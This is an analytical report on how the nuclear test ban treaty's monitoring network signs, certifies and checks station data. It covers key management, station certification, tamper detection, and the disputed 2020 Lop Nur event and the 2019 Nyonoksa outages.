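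Harris and Lober's *IDC System Specification Document* (2014) also requires the rebuilt centre to mark data it cannot authenticate, keep every key and certificate that stations have used, and be able to check old data again. Being able to recheck data matters because, in the 2016 design, once one part of the IDC has checked data successfully, other parts do not repeat the check, so an analyst looking at a waveform would normally be relying on a label in a database.

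The design by Harris and colleagues also records when each frame reached the IDC. If a host realised an hour after a test that its station had recorded the explosion, it could not send an altered version unnoticed, because the IDC, and perhaps other governments, would already have the original. It would have to change the readings before they left the station, or hold them back and later explain the gap. Holding them back would give the host some time, because the specification requires the IDC to accept readings for at least ten days after they are recorded.

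The IDC forwards station data to governments in CD-1.1 format in near real time. National data centres can fetch the stations' key certificates from a directory and repeat the signature check themselves. Crawford and Chadwick add that national centres can also keep their own record of failed signatures, which makes it harder for anyone in Vienna to hide a failure.

### Stations that send messages

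Auxiliary seismic stations and radionuclide stations send separate messages, usually by e-mail, instead of a continuous stream.

Once the primary stations have detected an event, the IDC requests data from every auxiliary seismic station within 30 degrees (about 3,300 kilometres) of the estimated location, and from others likely to have recorded it. The request specifies the channels and the start and end times. The station can send the data as plain numbers, as compressed numbers, or as CD-1.1 subframes, which are converted into text and keep their signatures.

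The choice affects how much a signature proves. The request shows the host exactly which minutes of data the IDC wants. If the station signs its subframes as it records them, the signatures predate the request, and the host would have had to alter the readings before it knew that anyone wanted them. If the station signs only the outgoing message, the host has time to look at the requested data before it is signed. Neither kind of signature independently proves when it was made, so the advantage of signing earlier depends on the signing device and its clock.

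A station that monitors radioactive particles draws at least 12,000 cubic metres of air through a filter each day, leaves the filter for up to a day so that short-lived natural radioactivity can decay, and then measures it for at least 20 hours. This produces one spectrum a day, which is a count of gamma rays at each energy. Noble gas systems produce one or two spectra a day. A signature on the spectrum protects the numbers, but by the time the spectrum is signed, the filter has been at the station for a day or more, and at manual stations an operator has handled it.

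The designers chose S/MIME, a standard for signed e-mail, for these messages. The States preferred DSA signatures, but Crawford and Chadwick report that S/MIME had a label for RSA signatures and none for DSA, so the contractors had to agree among themselves on how to mark DSA signatures. They eventually got the signatures to work in the laboratory, partly by adapting the open-source program OpenSSL.

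### How a station gets its key

Crawford and Chadwick describe a procedure designed to prevent anyone acting alone from getting a certificate for a false key. A team at the station has the signing device generate a key pair in front of observers. If they are satisfied that this was done properly, they send the public key to a key management centre in one or more messages that the observers sign with their own keys.

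At the centre, registration officers check the observers' signatures and look for other evidence that the observers were at the station. The certificate authority issues the certificate once at least *m* of the *n* officers have approved the request. Crawford and Chadwick do not give values for *m* and *n*. If three of five officers had to approve, for example, two corrupt officers could not get a false key certified, and a genuine key could still be certified with two officers absent.

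Software from the British company Baltimore Technologies enforced the threshold. The certificate authority had an ordinary DSA key, so anyone who stole that key could have issued certificates without the officers. The designers therefore wanted at least two people present whenever anyone worked on critical equipment, and they wanted backups of the keys divided among several places.

Normally, a request for a certificate carries a signature made with the new private key, which proves that the requester holds it. Some signing devices deep underground or under the sea could not produce such a request. For these, staff at the site read the bare public key from the device, and the observers vouched for it in place of a signature. The team obtained a certificate this way in laboratory tests.

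By 2014 the procedure looked simpler, at least in outline. In Sandia's account, somebody uploads the public key from the station's security token through a secure PTS website. The CTBTO now teaches much the same steps to the people who manage station keys. In April 2026, CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* covered generating key pairs, submitting certificate requests, and retrieving and installing the certificates. (PKI stands for public key infrastructure, the whole system of keys, certificates and authorities.)

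Neither the slides nor the course agenda mentions observers or a minimum number of approvals. The PTS may still require both, or the host's operator may now generate the key alone. In that case, the PTS would need some other assurance that the key was generated inside the token. If the operator had generated it on a laptop, the certificate would look the same, and the host could keep a copy of the private key.

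Observers, registration officers and people who send commands to stations need their own signing keys, so the CTBTO has to manage many more keys than there are stations.

### Replacing and revoking a key

Crawford and Chadwick give each station key a lifetime of at least five years. The designers had not fully worked out what would happen after that, partly because they expected better technology by then. In their preliminary plan, the station generates a new key pair and signs the certificate request for it with the old key, so that anyone who trusted the old key has a reason to trust the new one.

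The station continues to sign with the old key until the new certificate is ready. Güralp's equipment works this way, and each signature includes an identifier so that the receiver can find the right certificate. A simpler device that cannot hold two keys has to start using the new one at once. It keeps sending data, but nobody can authenticate them until the certificate arrives.

Harris and Lober's specification requires a warning at least five days before a key expires. Five days is enough if an operator can reach the station or change the key remotely. But at a station like IS54 in Antarctica, a failed remote change could leave the data unvalidated for weeks.

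If someone steals a key or tampers with its token, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate early. Data centres check the authority's published revocation list before they accept a signature. An archive that may serve as evidence years later also needs reliable dates, because data signed before the theft are still good but a thief can backdate a forgery. The IDC's record of arrival times helps expose such forgeries, because a frame that arrived after the theft could not pass for one that had reached Vienna the year before.

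### Commands to stations

The IDC also sends instructions to stations, for example to calibrate a seismometer by feeding it a known test signal. An intruder who forged an instruction could start a calibration just as an explosion's waves arrived, or order a key change that left the station's data without a valid certificate.

The IDC therefore signs its commands. The station checks the signature, carries out the command and replies. Sandia lists the commands that need PTS authorisation: calibrations, measurements of a radiation detector's background, tests with a blank filter, and key management. Every remote command must pass a check at the station, including those a technician types during a remote session.

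To verify a command, the station needs the certificates of the people allowed to command it, and it has to find out when one of them loses that permission. Crawford and Chadwick considered letting stations look up the current list over the network, but not all stations could do so. A station that relied on a stored list might therefore obey someone whose authority the organisation had already revoked. The designers planned to reduce this risk by requiring the same command from more than one person, but they had not yet built that feature. They did limit how many stations any one person could command.

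An intruder could also cut the connection to prevent a revocation notice from reaching the station. The IDC would see that data were missing but would not immediately know why.

### The move to newer signatures

The PTS adopted the American signature standard in 1999, with DSA keys of up to 1,024 bits and the SHA-1 hash function. Miljanovic and colleagues report that both are now too weak. Researchers have found ways to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A host could in principle exploit this by preparing two versions of a record in advance, having the device sign one and later producing the other. It would not help an intruder on the line, who would have to match a hash he had not chosen.

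The replacement, ECDSA, needs much shorter keys than DSA for the same security. A 256-bit ECDSA key is roughly as hard to break as a 3,072-bit DSA key, but its signatures are 64 bytes long and don't fit in the 40-byte space in the original design.

Sandia's 2014 slides list ECDSA with SHA-2, a newer family of hash functions, as the method for signing station data, but the PTS did not deploy and test ECDSA in SSI until 2018, at stations including ones in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine. The tokens already supported the algorithm but needed a software update to use it. Miljanovic and colleagues do not name the curve or the key length, or say how many stations still had 1,024-bit DSA keys.

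The PTS also had trouble with the hardware. In August 2017 the maker of its preferred signing card, which cost more than €1,000, announced that it was ending production and would have the last units ready by mid-September. The PTS added support for a €56 card and tested it at Freyung, a primary seismic station in Germany. At that price, the card is a negligible part of a station's cost.

### The burden on staff

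The larger burden was on people's time. Crawford and Chadwick, writing in about 2003, when only a quarter to a third of the stations were sending signed data, give no budget figures but describe a great deal of work. At least six contractors around the world wrote detailed specifications for different parts of the system, in some cases with a separate contractor for each monitoring technology. Staff everywhere also had to follow stricter procedures.

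Training was especially hard. One of the two authors had introduced staff and users to the system and found that many struggled with the basic idea of public-key cryptography. Users who understood the system thought it worked but disliked the procedures, the demands on computers and the awkward software. Those who did not understand it tended to think the burden outweighed the benefit. These findings come from interviews conducted before the results of a planned survey were available, so they give little idea of how common each view was. But the interviewers had worked on the project and had little reason to exaggerate the system's unpopularity.

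Crawford and Chadwick called the result a qualified success and credited much of it to unusually motivated staff and government backing. Operators at an organisation with less of either might take shortcuts with the keys.

Some of these difficulties lasted. In 2019 Miljanovic and colleagues described the handling of keys and certificates in SSI as "a frequent source of deployment problems", and the PTS was working on a more automated method. The CTBTO still trains key operators, whom their governments nominate. It held the 2023 course online, in three-hour sessions over five days. The 2026 course ran for three days in Vienna and at the CTBTO's test centre in nearby Seibersdorf. It began with the basics of data authentication, and participants learned to install certificates in the PTS's own station software and in digitisers made by Güralp, Nanometrics and Kinemetrics.

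## Certifying a station and keeping it certified

A valid signature gives little assurance about the data if the seismometer is badly calibrated or if anyone can open its vault. The PTS therefore examines the whole installation, from the choice of site to the link with Vienna, before it accepts a station into the network.

The UN's catalogue lists the formal procedure, *Procedures for IMS station certification* (1999), as a four-page document with limited distribution. Herrington and colleagues, who prepared American stations for certification at Sandia, gave a much fuller account from a host State in 2000, describing each step.

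### The minimum requirements

Working Group B, the Preparatory Commission's committee of verification experts, drew up minimum requirements for every type of station in April 1997. They appear in CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997), and Coyne and colleagues were still reproducing the same tables in 2012. The figures that matter most for trust are these:

| Requirement | Primary seismic | Infrasound | Hydrophone | Radioactive particles |
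|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data delivered over a year | 98% | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Delay | 97% of data within 5 minutes | 97% within 5 minutes | 97% within 5 minutes | 3 days |
| Clock error | 10 ms; 1 ms between the sensors of an array | 1 ms | 10 ms | No figure |
| Calibration | Within 5% in amplitude and 5° in phase | Within 5% in amplitude, at least yearly | Within 1 decibel (about 12%) | Gamma rays from 88 to 1,836 keV |
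| Minimum in working order | 80% of an array's sensors | 3 sensors | 1 sensor per cable, with 2 in reserve | At most 7 days out of action in a row, 15 in a year |

Auxiliary seismic stations that already existed need to deliver only 90 per cent of their data.

The limits on timing and calibration are tight enough that errors within them hardly matter. Seismic waves travel at roughly eight kilometres a second through the rock beneath the crust, so a clock error of ten milliseconds corresponds to about 80 metres. Magnitude depends on the logarithm of the ground motion, so a 5 per cent error in amplitude shifts it by log₁₀(1.05), or about 0.02. A seismometer with half its stated sensitivity would lower the magnitude by 0.3, which by a common conversion formula would make an explosion look only about 40 per cent as powerful as it was. Calibration is therefore necessary for trust as well as for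 good science.

The availability threshold is a good test of whether equipment is reliable, but it would not stop a host from switching a station off while the waves from an explosion passed. Those waves pass within about an hour, and a station can be offline for seven days a year at 98 per cent availability, or 36 days at 90 per cent.

The 1997 report requires stations to sign every data stream digitally with a private key that nobody knows. Digitisers and signing devices must sit in tamper-protected housings. Boreholes, vaults and equipment enclosures must have active tamper detectors, and the station must send all the detectors' signals to the IDC. Coyne and colleagues add that the hardware holding the private key reports any attempt to tamper with it.

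These requirements include almost no numbers. The 1997 report does not specify how long a housing must withstand an attack or what a detector must detect, and it calls for only "some level of protection" against physical damage to field equipment. Whoever inspected a vault therefore had to rely largely on judgement to decide whether it was secure enough, whereas an engineer can measure whether a clock is within ten milliseconds. Working Group B wanted adequate protection at a reasonable cost, without an expensive redesign of existing stations. It also let stations due for installation in 1997 or 1998 add authentication later if no suitable device existed yet.

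Julien Marty of the PTS explains in *The IMS Infrasound Network* (2019) that, under the draft operational manual, data count towards the 98 per cent availability only if they are authenticated and come from a site with no sign of tampering. But the PTS had not finished defining its data security procedures, so availability calculated this way did not represent the state of the network well. The PTS therefore also calculated a figure that ignores authentication and so can include data with missing or invalid signatures. Marty reports this second figure, which rose for the infrasound network from about 83 per cent in 2007 to almost 98 per cent in 2014.

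The PTS has been stricter about dead sensors. Since 2013 it has excluded data from stations where the sensor gives no input or the signal never changes (Nikolova, Araujo and colleagues, *Operation of International Monitoring System Network*, 2015). Data from a radionuclide station count only after an IDC analyst has reviewed and categorised them.

### From the site survey to the certificate

The treaty gives coordinates for each station, but a survey determines its exact location. At seismic sites, surveyors measure background vibration. At radionuclide sites, they study the weather, natural radioactivity and any local man-made sources. The chosen site can be far from the treaty coordinates. Marty counts 11 infrasound stations that moved by more than 100 kilometres, two of them by about 1,500. The Preparatory Commission had to approve these moves after an assessment of their effect on the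 network. Its approval matters because noise at a site can hide a small explosion, however good the equipment is.

A contractor, usually chosen through an international tender, then designs and installs the station. The organisation in Vienna advises on construction and reviews the work, according to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*.

Meanwhile, the operator compiles the station's documentation. According to Herrington and colleagues, it covers land ownership, maps, circuit diagrams, the specifications of every sensor and digitiser, the physical security system, authentication of data and commands, communication equipment, spare parts, maintenance schedules and staff experience. The PTS can later check the station against this documentation.

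Engineers test the components separately. To measure a seismometer's sensitivity, they place it beside a calibrated one so that both record the same ground motion. To measure its internal noise, they place two seismometers of the same type side by side. The ground motion appears in both records, while each instrument's own noise appears in only one. If *P* is the power of either record at a given frequency and *γ* is the coherence, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how closely the two records agree, the noise power is

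*N* = *P*(1 − *γ*)

Under the 1997 requirement, a seismometer's noise must be at least ten decibels below the quietest natural vibration at the site, or at most a tenth of that vibration's power. In this test, the coherence at the quietest times must therefore be at least 10/11, or about 0.91.

To test the digitiser, the engineers apply a known voltage and check the number it outputs. They then replace the sensor with a resistor, so that the digitiser records only its own noise. They check its time stamps using a signal generator synchronised to GPS.

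Staff then monitor the station in operation, for at least three months at some stations, and look for outages, gaps, spikes and faults in the state-of-health data. Changing the equipment during this period can delay the evaluation. Three months is a short test of a requirement that applies over a whole year. The 1997 report notes that availability depends heavily on power failures, lightning and communications, and a trial can easily miss the stormy season. Even a random fault that occurs once a year on average has a 78 per cent chance of not appearing in three months.

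A PTS certification team then visits the station. After an opening meeting about the documents, the team may hand over a timetable of tests or announce each test only during the visit. The tests the PTS has specified include cutting the power, restarting the system, losing the GPS signal, losing part of the data, checking the security system, calibrating the sensors, sending an authenticated command and changing the signing key remotely.

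After a closing meeting, the team sends the host a formal list of issues under four headings: actions required before certification, strong recommendations, further information needed and corrections to the documents. The host replies, and discussions continue until the team is satisfied. The team then makes its recommendation to the PTS Certification Group, which decides whether to certify the station. The station has to "substantially meet the minimum technical requirements", so the Group can accept some minor shortcomings.

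### What the PTS took from the host at PS47

PS47 is a primary seismic station at Mina in Nevada, roughly 240 kilometres from the American nuclear test site. If the United States secretly carried out a small test there, PS47 would be one of the stations most likely to record it. Yet Sandia, a laboratory of the host State, did most of the preparation for the station's certification.

Sandia turned the PTS's manuals into checklists, collected the documentation from the operator and tested the equipment. In February 2000 it completed a separate evaluation of PS47's authentication equipment. It evaluated such devices in a simulated station, checking physical security, intrusion monitoring, signatures on data and commands, remote key changes and software security.

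Sandia also received live data from PS47 through the American national data centre. Its software stored each frame in readable form, so engineers could search for short segments of data, wrong status flags and signature problems.

Under Sandia's procedure for American stations, Sandia staff then make a rehearsal visit. They compare the diagrams with the wiring and the inventory with the equipment in the vaults, run the tests that the PTS has specified, and have the operator correct any faults. An office of the US Department of Defense then sends the PTS a certification manual that Sandia has prepared. When the PTS team arrives, Sandia leads the American side.

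The table shows where the evidence comes from under this procedure.

| Question | Evidence from the host's side | What the PTS can establish itself |
|---|---|---|
| Are the sensor and digitiser accurate? | Manufacturers' data and Sandia's tests | Results of a calibration during the visit |
| Is the signing device secure? | Sandia's laboratory evaluation and software review | Whether signatures, commands and key changes work |
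| Does the station match its documents? | Sandia's check at the rehearsal | What the team sees on site |
| Does it recover from faults? | Sandia's trial run | Results of the tests it requests |
| Does it deliver its data reliably? | Statistics that Sandia follows with the data centres | Its own record of the data that reach it |
| What still needs fixing? | Sandia's report on the rehearsal | Its formal list of issues |

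Even during the visit, the American and PTS teams carry out the tests together, but the PTS alone lists the issues and decides whether to certify the station. Herrington and colleagues say that PS47 passed, but they do not publish the PTS's list. It would be most useful to know how many faults the PTS found that Sandia had missed, because that would show how much the visit added.

Sandia's help was sensible in many ways. Sandia had far more experience with these instruments than the PTS, which was only three years old, and rehearsing at a station makes it less likely that an expensive visit will be wasted. But the arrangement gives weaker protection against the host. During a visit to a desert site, the PTS could check that the alarms and signatures worked, but it could not easily find a hidden function in the signing device's software. For that, it had to rely on Sandia's review or do its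 own tests elsewhere.

An independent check was especially hard because operators and manufacturers still lacked detailed authentication specifications. In 1997 Working Group B had planned seven phases of authentication work, of four to six months each. The second phase was to write the specifications, so they should have been ready by about the middle of 1998, but Sandia still described their absence as a problem in September 2000.

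Sandia's demonstrations helped to clarify the requirements, and by then suitable equipment was on sale. Sandia, a laboratory of the host State, therefore helped to work out what secure authentication meant in practice and then judged whether the host's equipment achieved it. There is no sign that Sandia abused this position, but a less scrupulous host could abuse it.

The PTS now tests more of the equipment before it reaches a station. *The International Monitoring System Infrasound Network* (Campus, 2024) describes an approval process for infrasound sensors, run with specialised laboratories. The process covers transport, temperature, electrical surges and compatibility with the network's main digitisers, and the PTS also checks each sensor it buys. The PTS therefore relies less on a host's word about the type of sensor, but someone still has to confirm that the sensor in the vault is the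 one the PTS approved.

### Revalidation after a change

A certificate describes a station with particular equipment in a particular place. If a later change significantly affects the station's response, its ability to detect signals, or the availability or quality of its data, the PTS reviews the station's certified status, a process it calls revalidation.

For seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations, the PTS's engineering section first presents the case to a Configuration Management Board, which decides whether the change requires revalidation. After the work is finished, the section sends a report to the Certification Group. *Process for International Monitoring System Waveform Technologies Stations* (Molero Alonso, Starovoyt and colleagues, 2023) lists the report's contents as noise, calibration, the status flags, data transmission, data security and updated documents. The section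 that manages the renovation therefore also presents the evidence that it succeeded, and the Certification Group that reviews this evidence is part of the same secretariat.

Campus lists reasons the PTS renovates a station, including old, corroded or unreliable equipment and failure to meet the requirements for calibration or authentication. At IS11 in Cape Verde, years of flooding had damaged all the pressure sensors. The PTS replaced them in 2023, along with the digitisers, the weather station, the pipes that reduce wind noise and the station computers.

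The work can take several years. IS35 in Namibia received new digitisers in 2019, new cables in 2023, and new power and communication systems, wind-noise pipes and reference sensors in 2024. CTBTO lists the station as revalidated in 2025. Unless it was reviewed earlier, IS35 ran for about six years with digitisers that were not part of its certified configuration.

In 2025 the PTS certified one new station, IS16, at Kunming in China. Marty reports that its installation was complete in January 2017 and that the PTS expected to certify it by the end of 2018, so certification came about seven years late. The head of the PTS presented the certificate at a ceremony, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. On the same visit, the PTS and China began certifying two Chinese auxiliary seismic stations, AS22 and AS23.

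The PTS also revalidated ten stations and one noble gas system that year:

- **Radionuclide:** RN1 (Argentina), RN49 (Norway), RN63 (Sweden), RN80 (United States) and the noble gas system at RN11 (Brazil)
- **Infrasound:** IS5 (Australia) and IS35 (Namibia)
- **Seismic:** PS17 (Finland), AS56 (Jordan), AS74 (Oman) and AS118 (Venezuela)

These reviews accompanied a much larger programme of replacement and renovation. CTBTO counts 62 projects at certified facilities in 2025, 13 completed and 49 still in progress. Some amounted to building a new station. Bazarragchaa, Martysevich and Bianchi (2025) describe the relocation of PS34, at Norilsk in Russia, and major work on the power supply and equipment of PS40, a Spanish array with 20 elements.

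Of the 62 projects, 32 were for radionuclide or noble gas equipment. Only four were at auxiliary seismic stations, even though these are the most common type. The host pays for the upkeep of an auxiliary station, so the low number probably reflects budgets more than the condition of the stations.

All such projects require revalidation, but three of the 13 completed in 2025 are missing from that year's list: RN7, on Australia's Macquarie Island, and the particle and noble gas systems on Wake Island, an American territory in the Pacific. The PTS may have reviewed them later. If so, the new equipment was in place for a time without PTS confirmation that it met the requirements.

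### The years between visits

The PTS gave more than 130 stations maintenance or technical support in 2025, on site or remotely, which is about a dozen stations for every revalidation. Most of this work was presumably too minor to need a formal review. Marty acknowledges that operators and engineers sometimes make small equipment or configuration changes without retesting all of a station's functions, and gives this as one reason why data that should have been sent after an outage are sometimes lost. A host that wanted to interfere with a station could disguise its changes as this kind of routine work.

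Many certificates are also old. *Collaborating with Station Operators for Developing the International Monitoring System Sustainment Strategy*, by Perez Campos, Grobbelaar and Rocco, reports on a questionnaire that the CTBTO sent to all station operators. Most stations had been revalidated once or never, although most of the systems had been running for more than 16 years. About 60 per cent of the stations might need infrastructure work, mainly on the power supply or housing. Theft was the most common form of vandalism, which suggests that physical protection is a practical problem at some sites even without a hostile government.

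The replies covered 197 of the 301 installed stations, according to *Station Operators Perspective as Input on the Development of the International Monitoring System Sustainment Strategy*. Operators of neglected stations may have been less likely to answer, in which case the actual situation would be worse than the replies suggest.

A station can stop working without losing its certified status, and not all the stations certified at the end of 2025 were working. AS57, at Borovoye in Kazakhstan, was among the certified facilities under renovation in 2025 and resumed operations that year after an interruption. The hydroacoustic station HA8, at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, is also certified, although one of its main undersea cables was awaiting a repair planned for 2026. CTBTO also made 18 urgent purchases in 2025 for stations that could no longer function or were at risk of failing.

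The availability thresholds are not yet strictly binding either. Marty explains that the 98 per cent requirement will apply in full only when the treaty is in force. For 2014 to 2017 the Commission set an interim target of 90 per cent. In 2014 the infrasound and primary seismic networks passed it, with 97.7 and 95.7 per cent according to Nikolova and colleagues. The hydroacoustic network reached only 88.8 per cent, the particle stations 83 per cent and the noble gas systems 75 per cent.

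Certification is therefore good evidence that a station could produce accurate, signed data when the PTS examined it. It is much weaker evidence that the host has changed nothing since, because a host that intended to cheat would wait until the team had left. Its lasting benefit is a record of how the station should look and behave. The PTS can compare later data with that record and ask to visit if they differ, although its legal right of access still depends on individual agreements.

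Regular calibration is the most direct way to make that comparison. Seismic stations have an electrical calibration every year. Kramer, Doury and colleagues (2025) warn that this method may miss slow changes and is not traceable, meaning that its results are not linked to recognised measurement standards.

Some infrasound stations now have a second, reference sensor, and software continuously compares the two sensors' readings. Campus gives one example in which the comparison revealed that somebody had swapped the operational and reference channels at the digitiser during maintenance, and another in which it revealed flooding. A yearly check might have taken months to find either problem. But both sensors are at the same site and run by the same operator, so the comparison is much better at catching mistakes than at catching a host that interferes with both sensors in the same way.

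## Detecting tampering, false signals and missing data

A host that wanted to hide an explosion could alter its station's data after the station signed it, interfere with the sensor so that the station signed a false record, or send nothing. Checking the signatures reveals altered data almost automatically, but it does not show whether the sensor was fed a false signal or why data is missing. In those two cases, the best evidence usually comes from outside the host's territory.

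### Data altered after signing

A failed signature check means that the data differ from what the station signed, or that the IDC checked them against the wrong key. It does not show who was responsible or whether anyone meant harm. A software fault or a badly installed certificate can make a check fail just as tampering can, and because keys and certificates often cause routine problems, most failures probably have innocent causes.

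The IDC can often find out why data failed the check by having the station resend the data from its own store. If the new copy passes, comparing the two copies shows exactly which readings changed, and analysts can see whether the damage was random or removed a signal. If the new copy also fails, the fault is probably in the signing equipment or the certificate.

An intruder on the communication line therefore gains little by altering data. He cannot replay old frames unnoticed, because they carry their original timestamps. At most he can keep valid data from reaching the IDC for a while, much as he could by cutting the line.

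### Interference before signing

A false reading from a sensor or its cable still gets a valid signature. Signing the data close to the source reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, so the PTS also relies on several kinds of evidence from the station.

Tamper switches detect when somebody opens a vault or an equipment cabinet. At stations that send CD-1.1 data, the signed subframe includes the alarm, so nobody can delete it without invalidating the signature. Technicians routinely open cabinets for legitimate work, so the PTS has to compare each alarm with the maintenance schedule and the operator's explanation to interpret it. An alarm during a planned repair does not show whether the technician did anything else. A door switch also cannot detect interference outside the enclosure.

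State-of-health data can reveal a loss of power, a drifting clock or a lost GPS signal. They are useful only if the status flags work, so Sandia's rehearsals for certification included a check that stations reported their status correctly. In 2025 the CTBTO installed an improved state-of-health system, based on an American contribution, in a test environment. Staff were still validating it at the end of the year.

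The readings themselves can also show signs of tampering. Herrington and colleagues describe comparing a station's noise with the site's historical background. If the noise suddenly drops or loses its usual daily pattern, somebody may have moved, covered or disconnected the sensor, although a broken instrument can cause the same changes. Calibration tests the sensor's response more directly, but only while it is running.

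A visit can uncover what remote checks miss. If a PTS team compared the equipment with the diagrams and inventory, as Sandia did, it might find an unexplained device or cable. But the team would probably arrive months after the event, and the host would know it was coming.

All this evidence comes from premises the host controls. A careless host would probably leave an inconsistency, but a government with enough time and skill might keep the alarms, status data and readings consistent. It has no such control over stations in other countries.

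### Comparison with stations abroad

Suppose stations in neighbouring countries show that an event occurred at noon, 400 kilometres from a station in the host country. Its first waves travel at about eight kilometres a second, so they should reach the host's station about 50 seconds later. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, gives two seconds as the largest difference the IDC allows between a predicted and an observed arrival. Analysts therefore know to within two seconds where to look in the host's record. If a good station shows no signal there, the host needs to explain why.

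A missing signal is more suspicious if the station has reliably recorded similar events in the past. Kitov uses old bulletins to calculate how often each station records events from a given area, and gives more weight to reliable stations when deciding whether a set of signals belongs to a real event. The same statistics could help to judge a missing signal. If a station recorded 95 of the last 100 comparable events, it had about a 5 per cent chance of missing the next one without any tampering. For two such stations in the same country, the chance that both missed it would be 0.25 per cent if their failures were independent.

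To be convincing, a false record of a quiet hour would also need the right signals from earthquakes that nobody could have predicted. The IDC reports around 100 events a day, according to Coxhead and Jepsen, or about four an hour, and a sensitive station should record some of them. The host would have little time to add these signals, because a primary station has to deliver nearly all its data within five minutes. Adding a false signal is also risky, because stations abroad would record no matching event.

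Different technologies provide further checks. Seismic stations on land can detect an explosion in the sea, which helps in the Arctic and the Mediterranean, where hydroacoustic coverage is limited. Radioactive gas from an underground test may leak and drift across a border. Crawford and Chadwick argue that this variety preserves the weight of the evidence even if somebody compromises the signatures at one or a few sites.

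These comparisons work only if several stations record the event. Once the network is complete, at least three primary seismic stations should lie within 20 degrees (about 2,200 kilometres) of any point on the continents. But a small explosion may be too weak for them to detect. Small natural events are also far more common than large ones, so analysts have more candidates to sort through and less information about each.

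CTBTO (2026) says the network can detect explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty also bans smaller explosions, so CTBTO (2025) was too broad in declaring, a few months earlier, that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet".

The threshold is lower in some places. An array of 16 sensors can in theory detect signals a quarter as strong as a single sensor can. Recordings of past explosions at a known test site also help analysts recognise new ones, perhaps as small as a few tonnes, according to a 2020 study by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off an underground chemical explosion intended to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it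 conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno, speaking in Geneva, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 that was small enough to fall below the network's threshold (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). He said China had tried to hide the test by "decoupling", which means setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic waves.

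On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time of the alleged test as 09:18 UTC and its magnitude as 2.75. PS23, an IMS station in Kazakhstan, recorded the signal, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The station is about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, China's main nuclear test site. The American case therefore rested on a record from a third country, and other experts could examine that record.

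On the same day, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Yeaw had described "a singular explosion" at Lop Nur, but the CTBTO's estimated locations for the events are about 60 kilometres apart. Osugi (2026) reports in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that both are more than 100 kilometres from the test site. The CTBTO concluded that its data alone could not establish the cause.

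The CTBTO's statement of 6 February said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day in question. Osugi finds it unclear why the CTBTO mentioned the two events only later. A likely reason is that they were too small for the IDC's routine bulletin, and staff looked again once they knew the exact minute to check.

NORSAR, a Norwegian research foundation that monitors nuclear tests, also found the signal and estimated its size as equivalent to 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they can be in an explosion. But a small earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially in recordings from only one good station, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

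The estimate doesn't rule out a larger, decoupled test. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that decoupling in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. If NORSAR's figure assumes an ordinary explosion in solid rock, a decoupled test could have had a yield of 60 to 600 tonnes. The signal's size is therefore consistent with both the kind of test the United States described and a small earthquake.

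Kitov reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020, using a method that searches for signals resembling those of earlier events. He found 30 possible events in a wide area around Lop Nur, while the IDC's reviewed bulletin listed one. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggests mining or other industrial work. Analysts had not reviewed the 30 events, and Kitov did not identify any of them as the alleged test.

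The single event in the bulletin, at 10:38 UTC on 22 June, had a magnitude of 3.87, large enough for the IDC to match 19 arrivals to it. The ground motion from a magnitude 2.75 event is about 13 times weaker, and NORSAR had one good record to work with. Kitov estimates that the IDC's bulletin for this region is complete only above about magnitude 4.0.

Other evidence has not settled the question. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found the satellite images inconclusive, and nobody has announced finding radioactive material from a test. China calls the accusation groundless. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, from the German research institute SWP, accepts that the seismic evidence is inconclusive but argues that Germany should seriously consider the possibility of a violation, partly because China has not offered a convincing alternative explanation.

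The dispute is about how to interpret the Kazakh record, and the Chinese denials that Liang and Osugi quote do not suggest that anyone forged it. Authentication worked, but one authentic record was not enough to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake.

Outsiders have less to check in the accusations against Russia. The United States has voiced suspicions about both countries in its compliance reports since 2019. It suspects Russia of extremely small tests inside a containment structure on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Questions Russian CTBT Compliance*. American intelligence based this suspicion partly on Russia's supposed failure to affirm that the treaty bans explosions of any size. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, again without identifying a Russian test. The public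 accusations appear to include no date or signal to compare with records abroad, and tests this small might leave no signal in those records.

### The Russian stations that went silent in 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at Nyonoksa, a Russian weapons test site on the White Sea, killed at least five people and released radioactive material. American researchers concluded that Russia had probably been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Within days, most of Russia's radionuclide stations stopped sending data to Vienna.

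*Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that only two of the seven stations were still sending data by 13 August. Many news reports counted four silent stations instead of five, probably because they left out Peleduy. The table combines the reported outages with the plume simulation that Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, published at the time. The arrival times come from the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*.

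| Station | Stopped sending | Simulated arrival of the plume | Status around 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August, 12:00 UTC | Still silent |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August, 12:00 UTC | Still silent |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August, 18:00 UTC | Accounts differ |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Outside the map | Sending again |
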